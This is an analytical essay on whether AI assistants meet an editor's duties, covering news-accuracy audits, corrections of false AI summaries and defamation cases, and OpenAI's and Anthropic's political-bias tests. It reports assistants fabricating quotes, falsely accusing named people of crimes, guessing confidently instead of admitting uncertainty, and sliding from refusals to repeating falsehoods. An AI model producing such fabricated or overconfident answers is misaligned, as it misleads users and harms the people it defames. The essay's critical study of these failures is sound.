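In March 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center published a narrower test, of sourcing alone. They took 200 excerpts from articles by 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity's free version failed on 37 percent and Grok 3 on 94 percent. Their answers rarely signalled uncertainty. ChatGPT, for example, misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers.

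The researchers deliberately picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so a search engine was certain to do well. Few people would give a chatbot this task. The results show that the tools were bad at attribution in early 2025, but not how often they misled people who asked about the news.

Chatbots did much better in the test by NPR and NewsGuard, which NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes. The researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

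An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It failed completely if it did none of these, and was "muddled" if it did only some. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed completely in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15 percent.

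NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. That standard is generous to search engines, yet the chatbots still did better. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the search engines' failure rate, and 15 stories are a small sample.

Nearly a fifth of the chatbots' answers were muddled, which can still mislead readers. For example, Meta AI told the researchers that a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had not published the story, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI said it could not find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

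Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and that many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context and links. The first point is fair, since most people don't ask about Kremlin fabrications. But verification matters a great deal for propaganda, and a company can't expect its users to know when they are asking about it.

NPR found that AI answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines did, so the chatbots' advantage did not come from citing better sources. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, has separately criticised such links, and Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covered its findings in September.

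Full Fact's benchmark, first reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is the audit that comes closest to testing an editor's wider duties. Full Fact staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility". The last criterion covers whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced, avoid spreading misinformation and help people take part in public life.

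For this first report, fact-checkers marked the answers to 22 questions by hand. The models were reliable on many of the questions, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the most sensitive ones. But some models gave out-of-date rules as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Someone who relied on such an answer could miss out on a benefit or be unable to vote.

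Consistency is an unusual thing to ask of an editor, because everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same article. If it is wrong, readers can discuss the error and complain. An assistant may give one person a wrong answer on Sunday and another person a right one on Monday. The first person might never learn of the error, and the company could truthfully say it can't reproduce it. Repeating tests daily, as Full Fact does, is one of the few ways outsiders can catch such inconsistencies.

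### How much weight the results can bear

The broadcasters who graded the assistants are also in dispute with the companies that make them. According to Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference, the EBU and its partners are demanding, in a campaign called "Facts In, Facts Out", that AI companies use news only with permission and pay for it. Evidence that assistants distort journalism helps that campaign. DW, the German international broadcaster, took part in the study and reported on both the study and the campaign.

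This interest is a reason to look closely at the grades, but it does not discredit them. The journalists didn't know which assistant they were grading, and the EBU published its definitions, its counts and dozens of examples. A stake in the outcome can't make a fabricated quote appear in an answer, though it could affect judgements of tone. The Dutch broadcasters, for instance, objected when ChatGPT wrote of "positive developments" in the fight against climate change, because "positive" expresses a value. They were applying a public broadcaster's standard of impartiality, and many newspapers would print the phrase. Such complaints were a small part of the total, however, so excluding them would not change the results much.

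The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the assistants' answers, since they gave links more reliably in English than in other languages. But each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, and the EBU accepts that the broadcasters probably interpreted the scale somewhat differently.

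A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody graded a human newsroom in the same way. Newspapers also make plenty of mistakes, and few articles get the scrutiny that these answers did. Some of the journalists said that checking a single answer could take hours. In a fair comparison, reporters would answer the same 30 questions in a few hundred words, to a deadline, and graders would receive their answers mixed with the assistants'. Without that comparison, the 45 percent figure shows how far assistants fell short of a standard, but not how much worse they were than journalists.

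Most newspapers would do badly on sourcing, because a good news report may contain no links at all, and under the study's rules that is enough to count as a significant issue. The toolkit justifies this stricter rule on the grounds that no editor checks an assistant's answer before the user sees it, so the user needs a way to check it. Links are a poor substitute for an editor if hardly anyone follows them, and *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. But links also help users who never click, because journalists, fact-checkers and rivals can use them to find mistakes.

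The results are also ageing. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the study appeared in October 2025, so 45 percent is not a reliable error rate for today's assistants. The EBU (2025) said it wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it was still quoting the 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer tests by NPR and Full Fact suggest that assistants have become more reliable, but they used different questions and scales, so they can't show by how much.

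Assistants now refuse to answer much less often, which looks like a change for the worse. In NewsGuard's audit of August 2024, ten leading chatbots declined 31 percent of questions about false claims in the news and repeated the claim in 18 percent of cases. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes the figures for a year later, when they declined none and repeated the claim in 35 percent. But the share of responses that were neither refusals nor repetitions of the claim also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the updates made the chatbots more useful for some questions while amplifying misinformation.

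### Verification without a telephone

Very few of the failures in these audits happened because an assistant can't phone a witness as a reporter can. The climate statistic was in the source that ChatGPT cited. Meta AI could have looked for the soldiers story on *Le Point*'s website. For an assistant, then, verification can mean checking its answer against the best available documents before giving it to the user.

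The question about the Myanmar earthquake shows what this involves. An assistant should first open the page it plans to cite and confirm that the death toll is there. It should check the date, because early counts are too low, and look for a later one. If several websites carry the same number, it should find out whether they all took it from one news agency, which would make them a single source. It should ask who did the counting and whether they had a reason to distort the total. Finally, it should describe the number correctly. Several assistants mentioned a US Geological Survey figure of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, but some didn't explain that it came from a forecasting model, which gave a 35 percent probability that the toll would fall in that range.

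Software can do some of these checks better than people can. If an assistant quotes a page it cites, a simple program can search the page for those exact words. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's bin collectors were on strike, Perplexity gave two quotes that appeared in none of its sources and a third that it had altered. Such a program would have flagged all three before anyone read them. Translated quotes are harder to match, but there is little excuse for not checking quotes in the original language.

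A second look also helps with the rest of an answer. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that he gets better results if he asks a chatbot to go back over the evidence and summarise it again. If he is right, a company could have its assistant do this before it shows an answer, at least for questions about the news. This would cost money and make users wait a few more seconds, just as checking takes money and time in a newsroom.

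Verification sometimes ends in the conclusion that nobody knows yet, and assistants have been reluctant to reach it. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled the gap with explanation where a good reporter would have set out the limits of what was known. OpenAI researchers, whom the EBU quotes, trace this habit to the way companies train and test their models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is only 30 percent sure should guess, because guessing earns 0.3 points on average and honesty earns none. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when the probability of being right is greater than

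*c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50 percent, and if it loses three points, only above 75 percent. Editors set such thresholds informally, with a higher one for an accusation of murder than for a football score. An AI company that accepted a duty to verify would have to do the same when it trains its models.

Even a careful check of documents depends on someone having reported the facts. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of the rest. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned media more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. An assistant can compare every available document and still be wrong when propagandists have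 published a lot on a subject and reporters very little.

An AI assistant that cannot verify a claim can at least say who made it. In the NPR test, researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT had no way to count the signatures, but it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data.

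## Correcting false AI summaries

Checking will always miss some errors, and an editor who publishes one owes readers a correction. Apple faced that duty in December 2024, when an AI feature on its newest iPhones put a false headline under the BBC's name.

### A headline the BBC never wrote

The feature condensed several news alerts into a single notification, which appeared to come from the news organisation's own app. T3 reproduces the notification that caused the trouble, which combined three stories in one line and began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Willison (2024), a software developer, noted that the feature had also turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". According to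 Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025), another alert with the BBC's logo gave Luke Littler as the winner of a darts final that had not yet begun.

The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the BBC complained in December and that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Silicon Republic lists the changes: a warning that the feature was still a test version, italics for the summaries, and a way to switch them off for individual apps. Critics replied that a label would not make a false headline true. In mid-January, after a faulty summary of *Washington Post* alerts, Apple suspended the feature for all news and entertainment apps.

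Apple brought news summaries back later in 2025 with iOS 26, its next major iPhone software update. Users now choose whether to turn them on for news apps. Apple warns users that a summary may change a headline's meaning and that they should verify it, which shifts the duty of verification to the reader.

Reporters Without Borders had demanded that the feature stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard no newspaper could meet. It would have been fairer to ask Apple to fix its errors and tell the people who had read them. Neither the labels nor the suspension told those readers about the errors. Someone who glanced at the Mangione alert and put the phone away would have learned the truth only from another source. The BBC, whose name was on the alert, could not withdraw it.

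### Repairing, telling and recording

When a newspaper publishes a correction, it repairs the article, tells readers about the mistake and leaves a public record. An AI company can do some of these things without the others. It can repair its system without admitting that anything was wrong, or publish a record that none of the people it misled will see.

Even a repair is hard to confirm, given the inconsistency that Full Fact found in assistants' answers. If an assistant makes a false accusation in a share *p* of its answers about someone, the chance that *n* test questions all miss it is

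(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a company's fix has reduced the share of answers that repeat a false accusation to 1 percent. Someone who asks 50 times has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing the accusation, and might reasonably conclude that it is gone. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 answers, all without the accusation. But if 100,000 people each ask once at a rate of 1 percent, about 1,000 of them will still see it.

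Telling the people who were misled is harder still. A newspaper's next edition reaches much the same readers as its last one, but an AI company has to work out who saw the false summary. A company that stores its users' conversations could search them. Apple may have had nothing to search because, as Willison understood it, each iPhone generated its own summaries. If so, the only evidence of a false alert was on the phones that displayed it.

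When an AI answer defames someone, that person may be the last to find out, because often only the user who asked has seen the answer.

### What American lawsuits have achieved

Most people who have tried to force a correction have used defamation law. In the United States, Section 230 is no obstacle to them, as Volokh and Bambauer explain in *Can AI Libel You?*

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Judge Adams of Delaware later summarised the reasons in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The evidence did not support Walters's claim that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have believed the answer. OpenAI had proved that it displayed warnings, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the answer was probably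 false.

The court in the Georgia case based its decision on the reader and the warnings, so the ruling does little to settle whether OpenAI was the publisher. Its reasoning weakens the incentive to correct errors, because a company can display the same warning for years without fixing any.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a better chance. According to PPC Land, its sales staff noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River alleges in its complaint that Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above the search results, cited many sources for its claims, none of which supported them.

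American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. This rule probably does not apply to Wolf River. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the company's case as much stronger than some earlier ones, because the company does not appear to be a public figure and can point to lost business. Wolf River told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota court, without ruling on whether Google was liable, because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

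A victim's own denials are a poor substitute for a correction. According to the complaint, a customer with a $150,000 contract asked about the supposed lawsuit in March 2025. Wolf River's chief executive said it didn't exist, but the customer cancelled anyway. People expect a company to deny such things. A correction from Google might have worked, because the customer had believed Google in the first place.

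Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta and Google. Meta's AI had said that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its AI, and that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. The job may give Starbuck some influence over future answers, but it doesn't correct the false claim for people who have already read it. A small solar company is unlikely to receive such an offer.

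Starbuck's dispute with Google is more revealing, though most of this account comes from his complaint, which no court has yet tested. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted on X, tagged Google's chief executive and asked for a retraction. An employee contacted him the same day. Ten weeks later she wrote that her efforts to help had failed and that she had just resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department twice in the summer of 2025, and then listed 22 more false statements, including claims that he had shot a man in the leg and that a fictitious ex-wife had accused him of stalking.

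Google does not argue that any of this is true. It asked Adams to dismiss the case on other grounds, and in July 2026 she refused. The ruling depends heavily on Delaware's rules, which let a claim go forward if it could possibly succeed. But it also describes how a complaint could change a company's legal position, because a refusal to retract can be evidence of actual malice. Walters had no evidence comparable to the letters, which will count against Google if Starbuck can show that the people responsible for its AI knew of them and did nothing.

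The ruling also shows how little a victim can find out. Starbuck says that Google's AI produced false statements about him for 2,843,917 users, a figure he got from the AI. Google objected that he was relying on the same AI he called unreliable. That is a good objection, but Adams let the number stand for now because it could be right. The case now moves to discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. Adams took no position on who counts as the publisher, since Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory.

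### A right to accurate data

European data protection law offers a way to correct false personal information, regardless of who published it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and makes the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, responsible for its accuracy.

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025). The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and retrain its model to stop producing such results. According to noyb's page on the case, Ireland's regulator has taken the lead, and the complaint was still pending after a year and eight months.

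Under the GDPR, Holmen doesn't have to show that anyone believed the story or that OpenAI was reckless. If noyb is right, a warning is also a weaker defence than it was in Georgia. One of its lawyers, quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, argued that showing users "a tiny disclaimer" clearly isn't enough. But the GDPR protects only people, so a company like Wolf River couldn't use it.

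It is also unclear whether OpenAI can do what noyb asks. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth, in which OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts. Blocking is crude because it removes true answers along with false ones. ChatGPT has stopped telling the story about Holmen, and noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. But the underlying model may still lack the correct information, and the answers about Maduro's capture showed that ChatGPT does not always search.

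### Google as publisher in Munich and Berlin

The clearest ruling on who counts as the publisher of an AI summary came from a regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026. In January, when people typed a local publishing house's name into Google, the search engine suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted, the AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publishing house as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. It cited a law firm's article about a different company.

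The Munich court (LG München I, 2026) held Google directly responsible. It reasoned that the overview had its own wording and structure, that it made claims found on none of the linked pages, and that only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. The court also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because no website had made those claims. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) remarks that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

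Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts already recognise that many people read only the headline, and hold publishers liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. They also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, because the text came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

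The publisher's lawyers had emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and the lawyers resubmitted the complaint through an online form. On 10 February the overview still contained similar claims, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The judges left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. They held that once someone does complain, Google must compare the overview with its sources, even if the error isn't obvious.

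By the time of the ruling, Google's system was producing a different overview, which warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This was a good correction for anyone who searched after the change. The judges still issued an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, because the old claims could return. Their concern was reasonable, since even an unlikely error can become likely to recur over many searches. They did not order Google to tell the people who had searched in January about the error, and the publisher had not asked for that.

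Four days later, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view in a trademark and unfair competition case. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the court held that users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites, and that Google only supplies the technical framework. Grünecker thinks this view better fits how AI search works in practice, and warns that treating every summary as Google's own statement could lead to excessive blocking.

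The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. When an overview accurately reports what a website says, the person harmed can pursue the website, so the Berlin view is reasonable. When the overview makes a claim that no source contains, Google's system has produced that claim itself, and the Munich view is much stronger. Neither ruling settles the law. The Munich judgment is not final, and Google told DW that it would appeal.

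### How often newspapers correct their errors

Human editors often fall short of this duty too. Scott Maier, a journalism scholar at the University of Oregon, sent newspaper stories to their sources and asked what was wrong. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), sources found errors, including matters of judgement such as misplaced emphasis, in 61 percent of local news and feature stories from 14 American papers. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), a study of ten papers, sources identified factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they assessed. The papers had corrected 23 of these stories, or less than 2 percent.

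Sources are biased judges of accuracy and may call a quotation wrong because they regret it. Many factual errors are also small, such as a misspelled name. For these reasons, and because the studies are about twenty years old, Maier's error rates are not comparable with those from the EBU's study of assistants. The correction rate is more informative, because even if half of the reported errors were imaginary, the newspapers would have corrected fewer than one flawed story in 25.

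An AI company could fairly ask why it should accept a duty that newspapers mostly fail to perform. One answer is that the company's own efforts matter more, because most of an assistant's errors don't stay where other people can find them. A printed error does, so a source who discovers it a year later can still show the editor the page, and a rival paper can point it out. Some of the company's work is also easier. It can test a fix by asking its assistant the same question a thousand times, while an editor has no way to find out how a thousand readers understood a paragraph.

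### Complaint channels

A complaint channel is the cheapest reform. The Munich case suggests that a company should accept complaints at any address it publishes and have someone compare the disputed answer with its sources within days. Grünecker recommends that AI companies adopt such procedures, along with ways to trace an answer to the information it was based on.

Some people will complain about true statements. Some of the journalists in the EBU study needed hours to check one answer, so a company that receives thousands of complaints will be tempted to suppress whatever anyone objects to. A fraudster could then get accurate warnings removed. The Munich judges sensibly divided the burden of proof. Google had to provide evidence for factual claims that seriously damaged the publisher's reputation, but the publisher had to disprove a milder claim, that it worked with a particular debt collection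 firm. It lost on that point because it offered no evidence. AI companies could divide the burden of proof in the same way when they handle complaints.

### Notices to the people affected

Notices to users would come closest to a printed correction, and they are the hardest to get right. If 10,000 people asked an assistant about a local teacher and it falsely told 300 of them that he had a criminal record, a notice to all 10,000 would introduce the accusation to 9,700 people who had never seen it. The company could instead use software to find the false answers. If the software caught 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the other answers, the company would send 285 notices to people who had seen the accusation and 194, about four in ten of the total, to people who had not.

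Careful wording would reduce the harm. The notice could say that an earlier answer about the teacher contained errors and give the correct information without repeating the accusation. It could also appear inside the original conversation, where the user would understand it and someone else who shares the device would be less likely to notice it.

Correction notices also pose a privacy problem, because a company must record who asked about whom and keep that record long enough for a complaint to arrive. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but it also bars companies from keeping more of it than they need. A user who asked about a neighbour's criminal record, or about a medical condition, may prefer an uncorrected error to a permanent record of the question. If the user's device stores its own history, the company could send it a description of the false claim and let the device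 check for a match. That would protect the user's privacy, but it would not help anyone who had deleted the conversation.

Correction notices make most sense for serious errors, such as false accusations of crime, wrong voting rules or dangerous medical advice. If a company sent one for every wrong date, its users would soon start to ignore them.

### Public error logs

A log could list each significant error, how long it lasted, what caused it and what the company did. Researchers could look for patterns, and users could check old answers they doubted. Outsiders already keep partial records of this kind, but these need editing too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes an entry on Starbuck's case, *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026). The entry's summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated,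 attributes the sexual assault accusations to Bard. According to the court, the accusations at issue date from 2025, more than a year after Google merged Bard into Gemini.

The number of entries would be a poor guide to quality. A company that searched hard for its own errors would publish a longer list than one that waited for complaints, just as a newspaper that prints many corrections may be more careful than one that prints none. Regular tests by outsiders such as Full Fact would be a better way to compare companies.

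Logs could also harm the people they are meant to help. An entry stating that ChatGPT falsely called Holmen a murderer would create another page linking his name to the word "murderer", which search engines and AI assistants could find and garble again. Most of the names are blacked out in the Munich court's published judgment, and a log could do the same for private individuals. But people who had read the false claim could not then look up the correction by name, so victims would have to choose between being publicly cleared and keeping their names out of the log.

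## Political balance as AI developers define it

An AI system's answer about politics can mislead people without containing a false statement to correct. It may give one party's case three paragraphs and the other's a single sentence, or describe a policy only in its opponents' words. Broadcasters have rules against such imbalance, and so do OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude.

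### The written rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current edition in October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tell people what they seem to want to hear.

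In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses to train Claude, Askell and Carlsmith say they want Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum and to be seen as fair by them. They ask it to lean towards balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user wants one. It should generally keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do".

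Three questions about climate change show how the rules work. If someone asks whether human activity is warming the planet, both Anthropic and OpenAI want a plain yes. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to stay accurate on politically sensitive subjects, and they consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. OpenAI wants its model to be truthful about what it knows and what it is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If someone asks whether the government should tax carbon, the answer depends partly on values, so both models should set out the main views. If someone asks which party has the better climate policy, the models may answer differently. GPT can pick one if the user insists. Askell and Carlsmith rule out only unsolicited opinions, but Anthropic has also trained Claude on first-person descriptions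 of its character, and in one of them Claude says it isn't its place to offer an opinion on subjects such as abortion and gun control.

Much of this resembles due impartiality, the standard that Ofcom applies to British broadcasters.

| | Broadcasters under Ofcom | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions | Due weight for a wide range of significant views on major controversies | Objective by default, one side on request | Several views where there is no consensus on facts or morals |
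| Facts | No misrepresentation | Truthful, with doubts stated | Accurate and complete, even on sensitive subjects |
| Opinions | None from the licence holder, but some presenters may give theirs | Allowed when the user asks | Not volunteered |
| Who can change the rule | Ofcom, within the law | Users and developers, for most rules | Businesses that build on Claude, within limits |
| Who enforces it | Ofcom | OpenAI | Anthropic |

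AI developers' rules come closest to human editors' duties on how much weight to give each view. In an earlier edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI told its model to describe significant views fairly, explain how much support each had, and divide its attention accordingly. This is nearly Ofcom's rule, and it discourages false balance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old text with the new and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

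The biggest difference between a broadcaster and an AI assistant is that the assistant also writes on request. People often ask assistants for one-sided essays, speeches and letters, whereas a broadcaster would not draft a leaflet for any party that asked. Askell and Carlsmith don't regard such an essay as a lie, because both Claude and the user know that it isn't Claude's own view. Impartiality makes little sense as a standard for a single persuasive essay, but Anthropic can promise even-handedness, which means giving requests from opposed political sides the same quality of help and the same willingness to engage.

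An assistant also can't rely on a later answer to balance an earlier one, as broadcasters can with programmes in a series, because the user may never ask a second question.

Hard cases depend on who decides whether a question is settled. Most economists think that rent control reduces the supply of rented homes, while many voters support it and doubt the economists. Askell and Carlsmith ask for several perspectives when there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but they don't specify whose consensus counts. They also want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official scientific bodies disagree. A broadcaster in doubt can read Ofcom's past decisions, but no comparable rulings exist for assistants. Worked examples could partly make up for this, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

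The public seems to agree with the principle of objectivity more than with its application. When OpenAI compared people's preferences with its rules in 2025, it found high agreement on objectivity, but disagreements on political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. So people who want an objective assistant may still object when it says that a theory they believe in is false.

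OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution. How the companies measure balance therefore matters.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that sends a model two requests on the same political topic from opposite sides. Its 1,350 pairs of requests combine 150 topics with nine kinds of task, such as writing an essay, telling a story or making a joke. An AI grader judged each pair on whether both answers engaged with the request equally well, with similar depth and evidence (even-handedness), whether each answer acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether the model refused.

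To illustrate the scoring, suppose one user asks a model for a persuasive essay in favour of raising the minimum wage, and another asks for one against. The model gives the first user 450 words with three arguments and two studies. It gives the second 250 words with two arguments and no studies, and adds a closing paragraph on why many people disagree.

The model does well on refusals because it refused neither request. Only the second essay earns credit for opposing perspectives, because its closing paragraph mentions the other side. The pair fails on even-handedness because one user got a stronger essay than the other. The closing paragraph probably contributed to this by making the second essay less persuasive. To pass, the model could write both essays at the same length and with equally good evidence, and either add a caveat to both or leave it out of both.

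Fortune (2025) reported these even-handedness scores:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 | 66 |

Claude did not come first in Anthropic's own test, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't design the test to favor it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 28 percent on opposing perspectives, so most of its answers argued the requested case without mentioning the other side. It refused 3 percent of the time. All the models tested are now out of date.

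The gaps between the top scores are less certain than they look. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, 94 percent means about 81 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The margin of error would be a little over one point either way if the pairs were independent, but nine pairs share each topic. If a model that is unfair about gun control in an essay tends to be unfair about it in a joke too, the test is closer to one with 150 questions, and the margin grows to nearly four points. Gemini, Grok and Claude could then be level, though Llama would still be far behind.

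The score also doesn't show which side the failures favoured. A model with 81 failures would score 94 whether they all favoured the left, which would be a consistent political slant, or were split evenly between left and right, which would only make the model erratic.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader, so Anthropic's model was marking its own work as well as its rivals'. Anthropic checked a sample with other graders and found that GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on 92 percent of pairs, whereas two human graders agreed with each other on only 85 percent. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, but it doesn't show that the graders were right, because models trained on much the same text can share the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes disagreements over pairs in which both users got helpful answers but one answer was clearer or better argued.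 Claude marked these pairs as uneven and seems to have given more weight than GPT to the substance and presentation of the answers, so GPT might well have passed the minimum-wage essays.

A deeper weakness is that the method assumes the two requests deserve equal help. That is reasonable for the minimum wage, but suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, and another asks for one arguing that it wasn't. An honest model would present much better evidence in the second essay and would score worse for it. It could raise its score by overstating the evidence in the first. The companies would have to choose pairs carefully to avoid rewarding false balance, and that choice is a political judgement. For example, the opposite of "abortion should be legal" might be a total ban or a limit at fifteen weeks, and the limit is easier to defend to most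 people.

The test also covers only American politics and single exchanges. It reveals little about how a model handles news, because a question like "What happened at the border today?" has no opposite to pair it with. A model could give identical treatment to users who request essays on opposite sides and still begin every news summary with the facts that suit one party.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

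A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test with prompts closer to ordinary questions. It used about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics: one neutral, two from the left and two from the right, with one of each pair mild and the other emotionally charged. An OpenAI model graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, and lower scores were better.

Suppose someone asks, "Why do greedy bosses get away with paying starvation wages?" A model that replies "It's infuriating, and they should be ashamed" escalates the user's anger. One that replies "I believe the minimum wage should be higher" expresses a political opinion as its own. An answer that covers only the arguments for an increase is one-sided. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the user's concern as a caricature or refuse to discuss wages at all. A good answer would explain what keeps pay low and what economists disagree about,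 without scolding the user or sharing the anger.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than its earlier models. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and did worst on charged ones. Charged prompts from the left moved them further from objectivity than those from the right. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed any sign of political bias.

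The 0.01 percent figure understates how often political answers are biased, because it is a share of all answers and most conversations are about homework, recipes or code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so the company's upper limit would allow 250,000 biased answers a day.

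The test's main weakness is that none of its five faults covers factual error. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly measures whether ChatGPT acts as though it had opinions, amplifies users' emotions or covers only one side. The criticism is fair, though a broadcaster's editor would also want to remove these faults. An answer that calmly gave both sides of the wage debate but invented its statistics could still score zero, the best possible result, so the bias test needs to be paired with a test of accuracy.

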